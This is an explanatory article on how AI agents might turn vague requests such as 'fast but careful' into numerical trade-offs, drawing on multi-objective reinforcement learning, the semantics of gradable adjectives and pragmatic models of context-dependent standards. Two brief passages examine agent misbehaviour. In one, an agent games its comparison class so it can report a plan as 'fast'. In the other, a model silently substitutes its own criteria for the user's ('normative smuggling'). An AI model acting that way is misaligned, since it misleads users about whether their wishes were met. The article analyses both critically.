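# How agents turn vague preferences such as "fast but careful" into numerical trade-offs

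## What a request such as "fast but careful" leaves open

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. Many current agents are language models that work with files, databases and other software on a user's behalf, and users mostly instruct them in ordinary words such as "fast", "careful" or "slightly cheaper". When a job can be done in several ways, the agent has to compare them, and for that it needs quantities, such as a time limit or the number of extra minutes worth spending to avoid one mistake. Turning these words into quantities is partly a problem for linguistics, which studies what "fast" means, and partly one for decision theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards.

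Suppose a user tells an agent to clean a customer database of 10,000 records "fast but carefully". The records contain duplicates, misspelt street names and phone numbers in the wrong column. The agent has five plans, which differ in how many checks it runs on each record. It can forecast how long each plan will take and how many records will still be wrong.

| Plan | Time (minutes) | Errors left |
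|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 |
| B | 20 | 40 |
| C | 30 | 34 |
| D | 50 | 8 |
| E | 90 | 2 |

The example treats these forecasts as exact. Real forecasts would have some error, but the problem with the request would remain even if the agent could foresee everything.

### Five plans and no best one

An objective is one measurable thing the agent should do well on. Here the objectives are time taken and errors left. Smaller is better for both, so they are usually given a minus sign to make higher numbers better. Plan B then has the reward vector (−20, −40), a list with one number per objective. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines multi-objective problems this way, as ordinary decision problems with a vector in place of the single reward. In the survey's general setting, the agent acts over many steps and the vectors add up.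 Each plan in the table is treated as a whole, so it needs only one vector.

Single numbers can always be ranked from worst to best, but vectors can't always be. B leaves fewer errors than A but takes longer, and the two vectors alone don't determine which plan is better. One plan Pareto-dominates another when it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If the agent thought of a sixth plan that took 60 minutes and left 12 errors, D would dominate it, and the agent could discard it knowing only that the user prefers less time and fewer errors. The plans that no other plan dominates make up the Pareto frontier. Switching from one of these plans to another that is better on one objective always means doing worse on a different one.

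None of the five plans in the table can be ruled out, because each takes longer than the one above it and leaves fewer errors. Greater intelligence or complete knowledge of the database would not help an agent choose among them. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that finding the best option in such a case takes additional information about how to prioritise the objectives. Here, only the user has that information. The table has only five plans, but in many complex problems the frontier is extremely large, according to *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

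### Reward weights and exchange rates

A common way to force a ranking is linear scalarisation, which combines the objectives into one score by a weighted sum:

score = w_time × (−minutes) + w_errors × (−errors)

The two reward weights, w_time and w_errors, are never negative and by convention sum to 1. Each weight is the amount by which one minute or one error lowers the score. With both weights at 0.5, plan A scores −55, B −30, C −32, D −29 and E −46, so D narrowly wins. B wins if the weights are 0.6 on time and 0.4 on errors, A wins at 0.9 and 0.1, and E wins at 0.1 and 0.9.

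Only the ratio of the weights affects the ranking. Dividing w_errors by w_time gives the exchange rate, which here is the number of minutes the user would give up to have one error fewer. Equal weights therefore mean one minute per error. The plans have prices of their own to set against that rate. Going from A to B takes 10 more minutes and removes 60 errors, which comes to 10 seconds per error. From B to D the price is about 56 seconds per error, and from D to E it is 6 minutes and 40 seconds. The weighted sum picks whichever plan the user's rate will stretch to:

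| What one error fewer is worth to the user | Plan with the highest score |
|---|---|
| Less than 10 seconds | A |
| 10 to 56 seconds | B |
| 56 seconds to 6 minutes 40 seconds | D |
| More than 6 minutes 40 seconds | E |

Plan C is never chosen, whatever the value of an error, because it beats B only if an error is worth more than 1 minute 40 seconds and beats D only if an error is worth less than about 46 seconds. Yet C is on the Pareto frontier, and a user could have a good reason to want it, such as a meeting in half an hour. Roijers and colleagues describe a mine owner who prefers a site with some of each of two minerals, although a weighted sum would always send the equipment to a site with only one.

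Some researchers still think a single reward is enough for any task. The most direct statement of this view is Sutton's reward hypothesis, according to which goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Roijers and colleagues reply that converting several objectives into one requires a scalarisation function, which users may be unable to specify. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) mentions the same obstacle, that somebody must be able to write down in full beforehand the user's utility function, the rule that turns outcomes into a single score. Even if the reward hypothesis is true, the agent with the database still lacks this function, because the user gave it only a sentence.

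### Four things the sentence does not supply

The first gap is the choice of measurement. The table uses minutes to measure "fast" and wrong records to measure "careful", but the user specified neither. She might care about how soon she can use the database again, or how much of her own attention the job takes. "Careful" is even less clear. The table counts a misspelt street name and a deleted customer as one error each, but she may not see them as equal. She may also have meant a way of working, in which the agent makes a backup first and leaves doubtful duplicates alone, and an agent could do all that and still finish with 100 errors. Paul Égré's entry *Vagueness* (2026) in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the general pattern with words such as "good" and "intelligent", which leave open both which qualities matter and how to combine them.

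Grant the two columns, and the agent still lacks a standard, the degree a plan must reach to count as fast or careful at all. If the user's office normally spends a week on this job, all five plans are fast. If last month's script took five minutes, none of them is. Even plan A leaves 99 per cent of the records right, which is careful by the standards of a mailing list and reckless by those of a pharmacy. (Linguists who work on gradable adjectives, words that apply to a greater or lesser degree, build this dependence on context into the meaning of the word.)

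The request also leaves open whether either word sets a constraint, a limit that a plan must meet before anything else counts. Roijers and colleagues stress that a constraint differs from an ordinary objective because any option that breaks the limit is worse than any option that keeps it, however well it does otherwise. If "careful" sets a limit of 40 errors and speed decides among the remaining plans, the agent should run B. If "fast" sets a limit of 30 minutes and accuracy decides among the rest, the agent should run C, the plan that no pair of weights would select. The user may instead want the two objectives weighed against each other, with no limit on either.

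If the user does want speed weighed against care, the agent needs to know how much of one she would give up for more of the other, and her request contains no number from which to work that out. Asking users to type in the weights doesn't help much. *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (Sethuraman, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a user's remarks into weights for a robot, built partly because people find such lists of numbers hard to specify and interpret.

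Long before anyone gave instructions to a language model, experimental psychologists were giving instructions that left out how much accuracy to give up for speed. In reaction-time experiments, participants press keys in response to lights or other signals, and are usually told to respond as rapidly and as accurately as they can. Pew (1969), in *The Speed-Accuracy Operating Characteristic*, calls such instructions ambiguous and credits Fitts with showing that explicit payoffs reduce the resulting differences between individuals. The payoffs were points, later converted to money, for each combination of fast or slow and right or wrong. At the accuracy end of one participant's scheme, a slow correct answer earned 8 points and a fast wrong one lost 20; at the speed end the two figures changed places. More than fifty years after Pew, *Speed versus accuracy instructions in the response time concealed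 information test* still describes whether a participant in a two-choice experiment will favour speed or accuracy, without such guidance, as largely unpredictable. These results don't measure how language models behave, but they do suggest that the fault lies in the instruction, since people who share a language also interpret it differently.

The agent also can't work out the rate from the job itself. Pew argues that an error has no fixed equivalent in time, because allowing one more error saves more time when accuracy is high than when it is low. The table roughly fits this pattern, with each error equivalent to 10 seconds between A and B and nearly seven minutes between D and E.

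von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, put the point more strongly. On their account, costs and payoffs instruct a person about a trade-off, and any other instruction that manages to specify it is equivalent to a set of costs and payoffs. By that test "fast but careful" is no instruction about the trade-off at all. This seems slightly too harsh. From the phrase an agent can at least gather that both objectives matter to the user, which makes the extremes, A and E, poorer guesses than they would be after "fast" or "careful" alone. It gets little help with B, C and D.

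### Vague, ambiguous or just missing

Philosophers of language mostly reserve "ambiguous" for expressions with several distinct meanings, such as "bat", though in everyday speech it is fine to call the whole request ambiguous. A vague expression may have only one meaning, but that meaning has no sharp boundary, so in borderline cases the word neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.

The user's sentence contains both ambiguity and vagueness. "Clean" is ambiguous: to clean a database can mean to correct its records or to delete them, and an agent that picks the wrong meaning makes a disastrous mistake. "Fast" is vague. Ten minutes may clearly be fast for this job and ninety clearly not, but no particular second in between separates fast from not fast. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap, because taking away one grain never seems to stop a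 heap from being a heap. Specifying the comparison class, the set of things against which the user judges speed, removes only some of the vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* notes that "tall" still has borderline cases when narrowed to "tall for an eighteenth-century French man", and so does "fast for a database job".

Not everyone separates vagueness from ambiguity. Égré counts vagueness as a form of ambiguity in which the possible precise meanings lie close together, such as "taller than 185 cm" and "taller than 186 cm". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses "ambiguity" for both. But the distinction matters when the agent asks the user to clarify. A speaker can resolve an ambiguity by saying which meaning she had in mind, as in "correct them, don't delete them". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she can't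 resolve a borderline case this way. If the agent asks whether 30 minutes is fast, she may have no answer, because her own use of the word never settled it. She can choose a cut-off for the occasion, but she would then be making a new decision rather than reporting what she meant.

The request is unspecific about the exchange rate, rather than ambiguous or vague. No word in it has "56 seconds per error" as one of its meanings, or as the blurred edge of one. An order for filet mignon is unspecific about cooking in the same way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), which gives this example, a customer at a butcher's has no complaint about getting the steak raw, but in a restaurant he will protest that this isn't what he meant, even though the waiter has brought exactly what his words describe.

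### Why the gaps bear on alignment

Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, and the waiter's mistake is a small example of an alignment failure. Suppose the agent runs plan A and reports that it cleaned the database in ten minutes with 99 per cent of the records right. It can justify calling its work both fast and careful. But if the user would gladly have waited five minutes for every error avoided, plan A's 100 errors are as bad for her as 500 minutes of waiting, which brings its total to 510 minutes. Plan D would have taken 50 minutes, and its eight errors would have added 40, for a total of 90. The agent did what she literally asked, but by her own reckoning its choice left her seven hours worse off than plan D would have.

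A rate that is somewhat off will often do little harm. If the agent had run E for the same user, the total would have been 100 minutes, only ten more than D. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards found the same general pattern when people choose from a continuous range of responses: fairly large departures from the best choice often reduce the payoff very little. They regarded this as a nuisance because it makes payoffs a weak way to control a subject, but it helps an agent that has to guess at someone's preferences. The guesses to worry about are those that are wrong by a large factor, as with plan A.

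Designers of reinforcement-learning systems face the same hazard when they specify rewards numerically. Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an underspecified reward can produce behaviour far from what anyone wanted, and that a weighted sum may fail to capture the intended behaviour. Hayes and colleagues describe the usual workflow as half blind, because an engineer guesses at a reward, watches what the agent does, and adjusts the reward until the behaviour looks acceptable. One of their examples, which resembles "fast but careful", is the control of a wet clutch that should engage fast and smoothly, with little loss of torque. A first study combined both aims in one reward and got acceptable results. A later study tried several utility functions and produced some better controllers, although the first results had not shown that improvement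 was possible. Hayes and colleagues also object that this guessing leaves the engineer to make a decision that belongs to whoever has to live with the outcome.

With a language-model agent, the guess can pass from the engineer to the model, which makes it when the request comes in. Gur-Arieh and colleagues coin the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases in which a model meets a term with several legitimate readings and settles on one, bypassing the people who would otherwise have worked out its meaning. One risk they list is "normative smuggling", in which the model's criteria replace the user's own reasons but the result looks neutral. Their argument is conceptual and does not establish how often this happens, and they grant that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. The database agent has to pick a plan, but a user who gets back a clean database and the message "done" cannot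 tell that there were four other plans, or that the agent assigned a numerical penalty to errors in order to choose.

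## What "fast" and "careful" mean in the semantics of gradable adjectives

The numbers an agent picks should at least be compatible with what the user's words mean. On the degree analysis, a well-established account in linguistics, "fast" by itself draws no line between fast things and the rest. It relates a thing to a degree on a scale. Kennedy and McNally, in *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, build a scale from a set of degrees, a dimension such as speed or cost, and an ordering. "Slow" uses the same degrees as "fast" in reverse order. If the agent measures speed in records cleaned per minute, plan A has a degree of 1,000, plan B 500 and plan E about 111. The meanings are then:

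- fast(x, d) is true when speed(x) ≥ d
- "x is fast" is true when speed(x) ≥ s, where s is the standard for the comparison class
- "x is faster than y" is true when speed(x) > speed(y)

The adjective contributes only the relation between x and d, and something else in the sentence must supply the degree. No audible word does this in the positive form, so Kennedy and McNally assume a silent element, *pos*, that supplies the standard. The formula makes the standard s depend on the comparison class but doesn't specify how a listener works out the value of s.

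In the user's request, "fast" and "carefully" modify a verb, so the act of cleaning has a degree of speed. The analysis changes little, because adverbs and verbs are gradable too.

### Which comes first, "fast" or "faster"

Hans Kamp (1975) and Ewan Klein (1980) developed a rival approach that takes the vague positive form as basic and derives the comparative from it. In Klein's version, as Kennedy (1999) explains in *Gradable Adjectives Denote Measure Functions, Not Partial Functions*, "tall" divides a comparison class into things that are definitely tall, things that are definitely not, and an undecided middle. A different class can be divided in a different place, but the order of two things may never be reversed. "Kim is taller than Lee" is true when Kim counts as tall and Lee doesn't in some class. Likewise, plan B is faster than plan C because, in a class containing only those two,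 B is fast and C is not. Kamp's version is similar but uses ways of making "tall" precise instead of comparison classes, and neither version needs degrees.

Small differences pose a problem for Klein's account of comparatives. In *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics*, Kennedy imagines that Kim is 90 cm tall and Lee is 89.5 cm. "Kim is taller than Lee" is fine, but "Kim is tall compared to Lee" is odd, even though it also implies that Kim has the greater height. On Klein's account, the first sentence is true only because "tall" applies to Kim and not to Lee relative to some comparison class. "Compared to Lee" seems to supply such a class, so the second sentence should be fine too. The degree analysis avoids this problem because it treats the comparative as a direct comparison of two heights, without using the positive form "tall". "Tall compared to Lee" still contains the positive form and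 whatever makes that form vague.

This argument also rules out some versions of the degree analysis. If "tall" meant "taller than average for the class", Kim would be tall in the class of Kim and Lee, since 90 cm is above the average of the two. Kennedy therefore favours accounts that require the degree to stand out, or to exceed the average significantly, and half a centimetre is too small a difference for that.

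Kennedy admits a problem with the degree analysis. If adjectives need a silent element to become ordinary predicates, we would expect some language to require an audible one, but no known language does. Van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness and linguistics*, still treats the positive form as primary, though he warns that several of his views, including this one, are "at best not very common". The "compared to" contrast seems to me too small to settle the matter alone, but it is a real difference in what people can say.

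The same difference matters to an agent. If last month's run took 50 minutes, a run of 49 minutes and 59 seconds is faster than last month's, but nobody would call it fast compared to last month's.

### What the other forms add

The comparative is precise because it contains no standard for what counts as fast or tall. The sorites paradox depends on this precision. A speaker who says that one man is just a bit taller than another, and then feels unable to call only one of them tall, must already be able to tell their heights apart. But "faster" carries less information, since "A is faster than B" doesn't imply that A is fast, or that B isn't.

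Other constructions supply the degree in other ways. Kennedy lists "too tall to fit in this seat" and "tall enough to reach the ceiling", where a purpose fixes the cut-off. Suppose the user has a meeting in half an hour and needs the database for it:

| Form | What it requires of a plan | Plans that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| fast | speed at or above the standard | depends on the standard |
| faster than plan C | under 30 minutes | A, B |
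| fast enough for the meeting | 30 minutes or less | A, B, C |
| too slow for the meeting | over 30 minutes | D, E |
| as fast as possible | no permitted plan is faster | A, if all five are permitted |

"Fast enough" and "too slow" are only as precise as the purpose behind them. If the user names the meeting, the agent can look up when it starts, but if she says only "that's too slow", the agent has to find out what purpose she has in mind. The same goes for "slightly slow", which Kennedy's analysis treats as "slightly too slow". A user who calls plan C slightly slow has a limit that C just misses, even if she has never mentioned it.

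The nearest standard formula for "as fast as possible" is the one D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) give for "at least as fast as" in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. One thing is at least as fast as another when its degree of speed is at least as great. A plan is then as fast as possible when it is at least as fast as every possible plan. This definition is precise, but its result depends on which plans count as possible. If any plan the agent could physically run counts, the answer is A, with its 100 errors. Most users would mean the fastest plan that still does the job properly, and identifying that plan again requires the standard for "careful". The usual instruction in reaction-time experiments, to respond as rapidly and as accurately as possible, can't be followed literally with these five plans, because A is the fastest and E is the most accurate.

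### Standards at the end of the scale

Some gradable adjectives don't take their standard from a comparison class. A rod is bent if it has any bend, and straight, strictly speaking, only if it has none. Kennedy and McNally call such adjectives absolute, and adjectives like "tall" and "expensive" relative. If one rod is more bent than another, the first is bent, and if one is straighter than another, the second isn't straight. But one person can be taller than another when both are tall or neither is.

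Two modifiers help to tell the classes apart. "Completely" picks out the top of a scale, so it needs an adjective whose scale has one. "Completely straight" is fine, but "completely long" is odd. "Slightly" needs a scale with a bottom, just above which the adjective begins to apply, so "slightly bent" is fine, but "slightly long" is odd unless it means "slightly too long". "Completely" can also mean little more than "very", as in "totally intrigued by bowling", so Kennedy and McNally (2002), in *Scale Structure and the Semantic Typology of Gradable Predicates*, prefer "absolutely". They add a test with "for". A baby can be fast for a two-year-old, but a glass can't very well be full for a wine glass.

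Kennedy and McNally give "accurate" and "safe" as examples of adjectives whose scale has a maximum. The judgments about "careful" below are less certain because they rest on how the phrases sound.

| Word | With "completely" | With "slightly" | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | odd | only as "slightly too fast" | set by context |
| careful | odd, or "in every respect" | odd | probably set by context |
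| accurate | fine | odd, though "slightly inaccurate" is fine | no errors |
| safe | fine | odd, though "slightly dangerous" is fine | no danger |

An agent will find no natural stopping point on the scale for "fast", because a quicker plan is always conceivable.

"Accurate" does have an endpoint, zero errors, and on a strict reading none of the five plans reaches it. But people rarely speak so strictly. They may call a theatre "empty tonight" when a handful of people are in it, and Kennedy and McNally explain this as loose talk, in which the sentence is false but close enough to the truth for the occasion. Two errors in 10,000 records may likewise be close enough to zero to count as accurate. Context still decides how many errors are acceptable, but they are counted from zero, whereas the standard for "fast" could be almost anywhere. If the user had asked for the job "fast but accurate",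 plan E would have had a much better claim to meeting the request.

An agent that treats "careful" as a synonym for "accurate" therefore not only chooses a measurement but also replaces a context-dependent standard with one fixed near zero errors. "Careful" is more like "fast" than "accurate" in this respect. A child can be careful for a two-year-old, and one plan can be more careful than another without either being careful.

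If a user asks for a "safe" method, the agent should look for one that poses no danger, not just less danger than usual. For example, a method of merging duplicate customer records isn't safe if it destroys some records, even if most methods destroy more. "Dangerous" has a low threshold because even a small risk makes a method slightly dangerous, and a slightly dangerous method is dangerous.

The tests don't always agree. Kennedy and McNally cite "clean" as a word that strictly requires the maximum, yet in their 2002 version they accept "clean for a wine glass", which suggests that context sets the standard. The database agent, whose task is to clean a database, therefore can't tell from the verb whether the user expects no errors at all or a database that is clean by the standards of customer databases.

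### The weighting inside "careful"

"Fast" has one dimension once the agent knows which time to measure, while "careful" has several. D'Ambrosio and Hedden call an adjective multidimensional when its application depends on more than one underlying dimension, as "healthy" depends on the heart, the muscles and freedom from disease. They suggest that adverbs can be multidimensional too. Working carefully on the database plausibly involves few errors, many checks, and changes that the agent can reverse.

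In *The Double Nature of Negative Antonymy*, Sassoon calls "healthy" conjunctive, because a healthy person must be healthy in every relevant respect, and "sick" disjunctive, because one illness is enough. The word "except" offers a way to test how an adjective's dimensions combine. It takes something out of a generalisation, so "healthy except for high blood pressure" sounds natural, but "sick except for normal blood pressure" is strange.

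Sassoon tested this on 18 pairs of opposites by asking 25 people to rate how natural each sentence sounded on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding an "except" phrase lowered the average rating of positive adjectives by about 0.9 points and that of their negative opposites by about 1.8. After "not", the pattern reversed. Ratings fell by 1.6 for the positive adjectives and 0.5 for the negative ones, as expected if "not sick" means free of every illness. Individual words followed the pattern less closely. "Safe" lost 2.4 points and "dangerous" 3.0, a fairly small gap, although "not dangerous" lost only 0.3.

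"Careful" was not one of the 36 adjectives. "Careful, except that it made no backup" sounds natural, but "careless, except that it made a backup" doesn't, which suggests that "careful" is conjunctive. If so, it sets a list of minimum standards, and a plan with no backup fails even if it has very few errors. But Sassoon's typology also has a mixed class, which it links with relative adjectives, according to the summary in Linglib, an online library of formalised linguistic analyses. "Careful" appears to be a relative adjective. If it is mixed, good results on some dimensions might make up for the missing backup.

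Comparatives are harder still. Suppose the agent finds three versions of plan D, all of which take 50 minutes:

| Version | Errors left | Checks per record | Changes it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 6 | 1 | 90% |
| D2 | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| D3 | 10 | 2 | 100% |

If the agent compares D1, D2 and D3 by which is more careful on most dimensions, D1 beats D2 on errors and undoing, D2 beats D3 on errors and checks, and D3 beats D1 on checks and undoing. The ranking is circular, so this method can't identify the most careful one. Majority voting can produce the same result, known as Condorcet's paradox. D'Ambrosio and Hedden use this similarity to apply social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one ranking, with the adjective's dimensions in place of the voters.

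The theory's best-known result is Arrow's impossibility theorem. Suppose each dimension provides only a ranking, with no information about the size of the gaps, and there are at least three things to compare. Arrow proved that no method of combining the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- it always produces a complete ranking without circles
- it works for every possible set of rankings
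- it puts one thing above another whenever every dimension does
- it compares two things without regard to any third
- it lets no single dimension decide every case

If all the conditions held for "careful", there would be no such thing as being more careful overall. D'Ambrosio and Hedden find this implausible for most adjectives, since people use them without trouble, so they look for a condition to drop. Majority rule violates the ban on circles. Under another rule, one plan is more careful than another only if it Pareto-dominates it. This avoids circles but leaves D1, D2 and D3 unranked, and it would probably leave most pairs of real plans unranked too.

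They think it more promising to let the sizes of the differences count. If an agent can compare a gap in errors with a gap in reversibility, it can use a weighted sum:

carefulness = c₁ × (errors avoided) + c₂ × (checks made) + c₃ × (changes it can undo)

This is linear scalarisation again, applied to the dimensions of a single adjective. Before the agent can trade care against speed, it must weigh the parts of care against one another. An agent that looks only at the errors column has set c₂ and c₃ to zero. The meaning of "careful" doesn't fix the weights. D'Ambrosio and Hedden conclude that many sets of weights are admissible, so multidimensional comparatives are often vague. "More careful" may therefore itself have borderline cases, unlike "faster", which is precise.

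An agent told to be more careful needs to know the weights only when one part of care improves at the expense of another. If it adds a backup and changes nothing else, the new plan is more careful on any set of positive weights. Counting how many minimum standards a plan meets, which D'Ambrosio and Hedden attribute to Sassoon for words like "intelligent", would miss some clear improvements. If the standard for errors is 40, plans B and E both meet it and get the same credit, although E leaves 38 fewer errors.

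The parts of "careful" are also measured on different kinds of scales. Errors can be counted, but it may only be possible to rank mistakes by seriousness. Some impossibility theorems suggest that measurements on such different scales can't be combined at all. Hedden and Nebel reply in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* that this conclusion depends on too restrictive a view of measurement. If they are right, a combined score is possible, but the agent still has to choose one.

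The meanings of "fast" and "careful" give even less indication of how to trade one for the other. Kennedy and McNally note that "as wide as he is tall" makes sense because both adjectives measure length, whereas "as wide as he is punctual" is odd because the two scales have no degrees in common. Some sentences do compare across scales, such as a newspaper's remark that a baseball player was as cold as he had been hot in an earlier season. Kennedy analyses these as comparing how far each quality exceeds its own standard. A user who wanted a job done "as carefully as it is fast" might mean this kind of comparison, but she would still not have told the agent how many extra minutes to spend to avoid an error.

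## How listeners decide what counts as fast

The formula for "fast" leaves the value of the standard to context, so researchers have to find out how people use context to set it. The most direct way is to show people a set of objects and ask which ones are tall. In *How Tall Is Tall?*, Schmidt, Goodman and colleagues (2009) did this with 181 adults. Each adult saw one set of objects of different heights, in shuffled order and under an invented name such as "pimwits", and picked out the tall ones. The researchers then compared the answers with nine candidate rules for what counts as tall.

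Several rules failed badly. People don't apply one fixed height to every set, and they don't pick a fixed number of objects. Nor do they pick a fixed percentage. That rule predicted too many tall objects in some sets and too few in others, so no choice of percentage could rescue it. A rule based on the range of heights did much better:

standard = Max − k × (Max − Min)

Max and Min are the heights of the tallest and shortest objects in the set, and k is a number fitted to people's answers. The best fit was k = 0.29, so an object counts as tall if its height is in the top 29 per cent of the range. The rule's predictions of the share of people who would call an object tall were off by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with 28 for a rule that used a fixed height.

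A rule using the mean and standard deviation did as well in the first experiment. It failed in a second, with 107 adults, because it predicted that everyone would call a middle-sized group of objects tall, and people were divided. The range rule still fit the responses, with k at 0.27. So did a more complex model that sorts the objects into clusters by height and counts everything in the tallest object's cluster as tall. Schmidt and colleagues couldn't decide between the two. They tested only "tall", so using 0.29 for "fast" or "careful" is a guess.

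### A sixth plan changes the answer

Trying the range rule on the five plans is still instructive. Lower is better for both minutes and errors, so the limits run upwards from the smallest value. For simplicity, "careful" here means only that a plan has few errors.

- fast: at most 10 + 0.29 × (90 − 10) = 33.2 minutes
- careful: at most 2 + 0.29 × (100 − 2) = 30.4 errors

Plans A, B and C are fast, and D and E are careful. No plan is both, so an agent that looks for a fast and careful plan finds none.

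Now suppose the agent thinks of a plan F, which checks every record by several methods, takes 370 minutes and leaves one error. No other plan dominates it, since none leaves so few errors. The agent recalculates the limits with F in the set:

| Plans compared | Limit for "fast" | Limit for "careful" | Fast | Careful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 33.2 minutes | 30.4 errors | A, B, C | D, E | none |
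| A to F | 114.4 minutes | 29.7 errors | A, B, C, D, E | D, E, F | D, E |

D still takes 50 minutes and leaves eight errors, but it has become fast because something much slower has joined the comparison. Few users would want to wait six hours to get rid of one more error, and F changes the answer even if nobody would ever choose it. (It can also affect a weighted sum, if the agent rescales each objective by its range.)

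From an early age, people's judgments shift with the set of objects they are comparing. Barner and Snedeker (2008), in *Compositionality and Statistics in Adjective Acquisition*, asked four-year-olds to pick out the tall and short items among nine unfamiliar objects between one and nine inches high. Adding four taller or four shorter objects of the same kind shifted the children's choices.

The rule depends on the size of the gaps between options, which is a weakness here that it wasn't with heights, because the agent could equally well measure speed in records cleaned per minute. On that scale the standard is 742, and only plan A is fast. Adding F lowers the standard only slightly, to 718. Both scales put the plans in the same order, but B and C count as fast only when speed is measured in minutes. Schmidt and colleagues' experiments don't show which scale people would use for speed.

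A more basic worry is that the user hasn't seen the agent's list of plans. She may be comparing the job with how long last month's script took, or with the week her office needs to do it by hand. An agent that draws the comparison class from its own list can make almost any plan count as fast by adding a slower one. It could then report that it did what she asked, and the report would be true by the agent's own standard.

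### Deriving the standard from the reasons for speaking

The range rule describes judgments but does not explain why the cut-off should come at 29 per cent of the range rather than at 5 or 80. In 2013, Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman proposed that listeners work out the standard by asking what would make the word worth saying. Their model uses the Rational Speech Act framework, in which listeners reason about how speakers choose words, and speakers reason about how listeners will interpret them (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021, *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*).

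Suppose a colleague says that last night's database job was fast. The listener doesn't know how long it took or how short a job must be for the colleague to call it fast. Both know that out of ten such jobs, one takes 10 minutes, two take 20, four take 30, two take 50 and one takes 90. P(t) is the frequency of jobs that take t minutes, and s is the standard in minutes, so a job is fast if it takes s minutes or less. The model has three layers.

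**The literal listener** knows s and simply discards the jobs that are too slow:

L₀(t | "fast", s) = P(t) / P(time ≤ s) for t ≤ s, and 0 otherwise

With s at 20 minutes, only the 10-minute and 20-minute jobs survive, with probabilities of one third and two thirds.

**The speaker** knows the true time and chooses between saying "fast" and saying nothing:

S₁("fast" | t, s) ∝ exp(α × (ln L₀(t | "fast", s) − cost))

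Here ∝ means "proportional to". The logarithm measures how much probability the literal listener would give to the true time, and the cost is the effort of speaking. Silence has zero cost and leaves the listener with P(t). The number α controls how reliably the speaker chooses the better option. If s were 90 minutes, every job would count as fast, so the word would convey no information and a speaker who minds the effort would usually stay silent.

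**The pragmatic listener**, who doesn't know s, considers every pair of a time and a standard and asks how likely a speaker in that situation would have been to say "fast":

L₁(t, s | "fast") ∝ S₁("fast" | t, s) × P(t) × P(s)

Lassiter and Goodman let P(s) be the same for every possible standard, so the listener starts with no opinion about where "fast" begins. With α at 4 and the cost at 1, values picked for the illustration, the calculation goes like this:

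| Standard s | Jobs that meet it | Chance that the speaker says "fast" of such a job | Product | Probability of s after hearing "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10% | 99% | 0.10 | 25% |
| 20 minutes | 30% | 69% | 0.21 | 52% |
| 30 minutes | 70% | 7% | 0.05 | 12% |
| 50 minutes | 90% | 3% | 0.02 | 6% |
| 90 minutes | 100% | 2% | 0.02 | 5% |

Listeners settle on a standard in between because it has to be both informative and likely to be met. A strict standard makes "fast" very informative, but few jobs meet it, so last night's job probably didn't. Almost any job meets a loose standard, but then the speaker had little reason to call the job fast. In *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues illustrate the same balance with garden poles. A standard for "long" that 75 per cent of poles meet would be too weak, and one that only 1 per cent meet would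 be too strong.

The listener also learns about the job itself. After the remark, the probability of a 10-minute job rises from 10 to 45 per cent, and that of a 30-minute job falls from 40 to 12 per cent.

An agent could use the last column to judge its own plans. Plan A meets every standard in the table. Plan B meets all but the strictest, so it counts as fast with a probability of 75 per cent. The probabilities for C, D and E are 23, 11 and 5 per cent. These probabilities are more useful than a single cut-off because they show which plans are borderline. The model's result for C differs from that of the range rule, which classes C as fast, mainly because the model uses how common each time is as well as the two extremes.

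These numbers depend on the model's settings, though. With α at 1 and the other settings unchanged, the intermediate peak disappears and 90 minutes becomes the most probable standard. Xiang and colleagues point out that no theory predicts the cost, so researchers have to estimate it from people's answers, and the same goes for α. Researchers also disagree about which layer should work out the standard. Earlier simulations by Goodman and Lassiter suggested that the word's meaning is too weak if the literal listener does it, but Scontras and colleagues regard the question as open.

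The model also deals with descriptions rather than requests. The colleague knew how long the job took and chose a word for it, while a user who asks for a fast job is talking about one that hasn't been done yet. An agent can use the inferred standard if it assumes that people mean the same thing by "fast" in requests as in descriptions. That assumption is reasonable enough, but none of these experiments tests it.

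### Worked out on the spot or learned as a convention

Ciyang Qing and Michael Franke accept that standards serve communication but doubt that listeners work them out afresh each time. In Qing and Franke, in *Meaning and Use of Gradable Adjectives*, the standard is a convention, and speakers favour the conventions that work best on average. A convention works well if it gives listeners a good chance of arriving at the true degree. In the notation used above, its expected success is

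ES(s) = Σ P(t) × P(t | time ≤ s) over the jobs that meet s, plus Σ P(t) × P(t) over the jobs that don't

The first sum covers cases where the speaker can truthfully say "fast", and the listener updates on hearing it. The second covers cases where she can't, and the listener has only the background frequencies. For the ten jobs, a standard of 20 minutes scores 0.377, standards of 10 and 30 minutes both score 0.350, and 90 minutes scores 0.260. The best convention is therefore 20 minutes, which is also the standard that Lassiter and Goodman's listener finds most probable.

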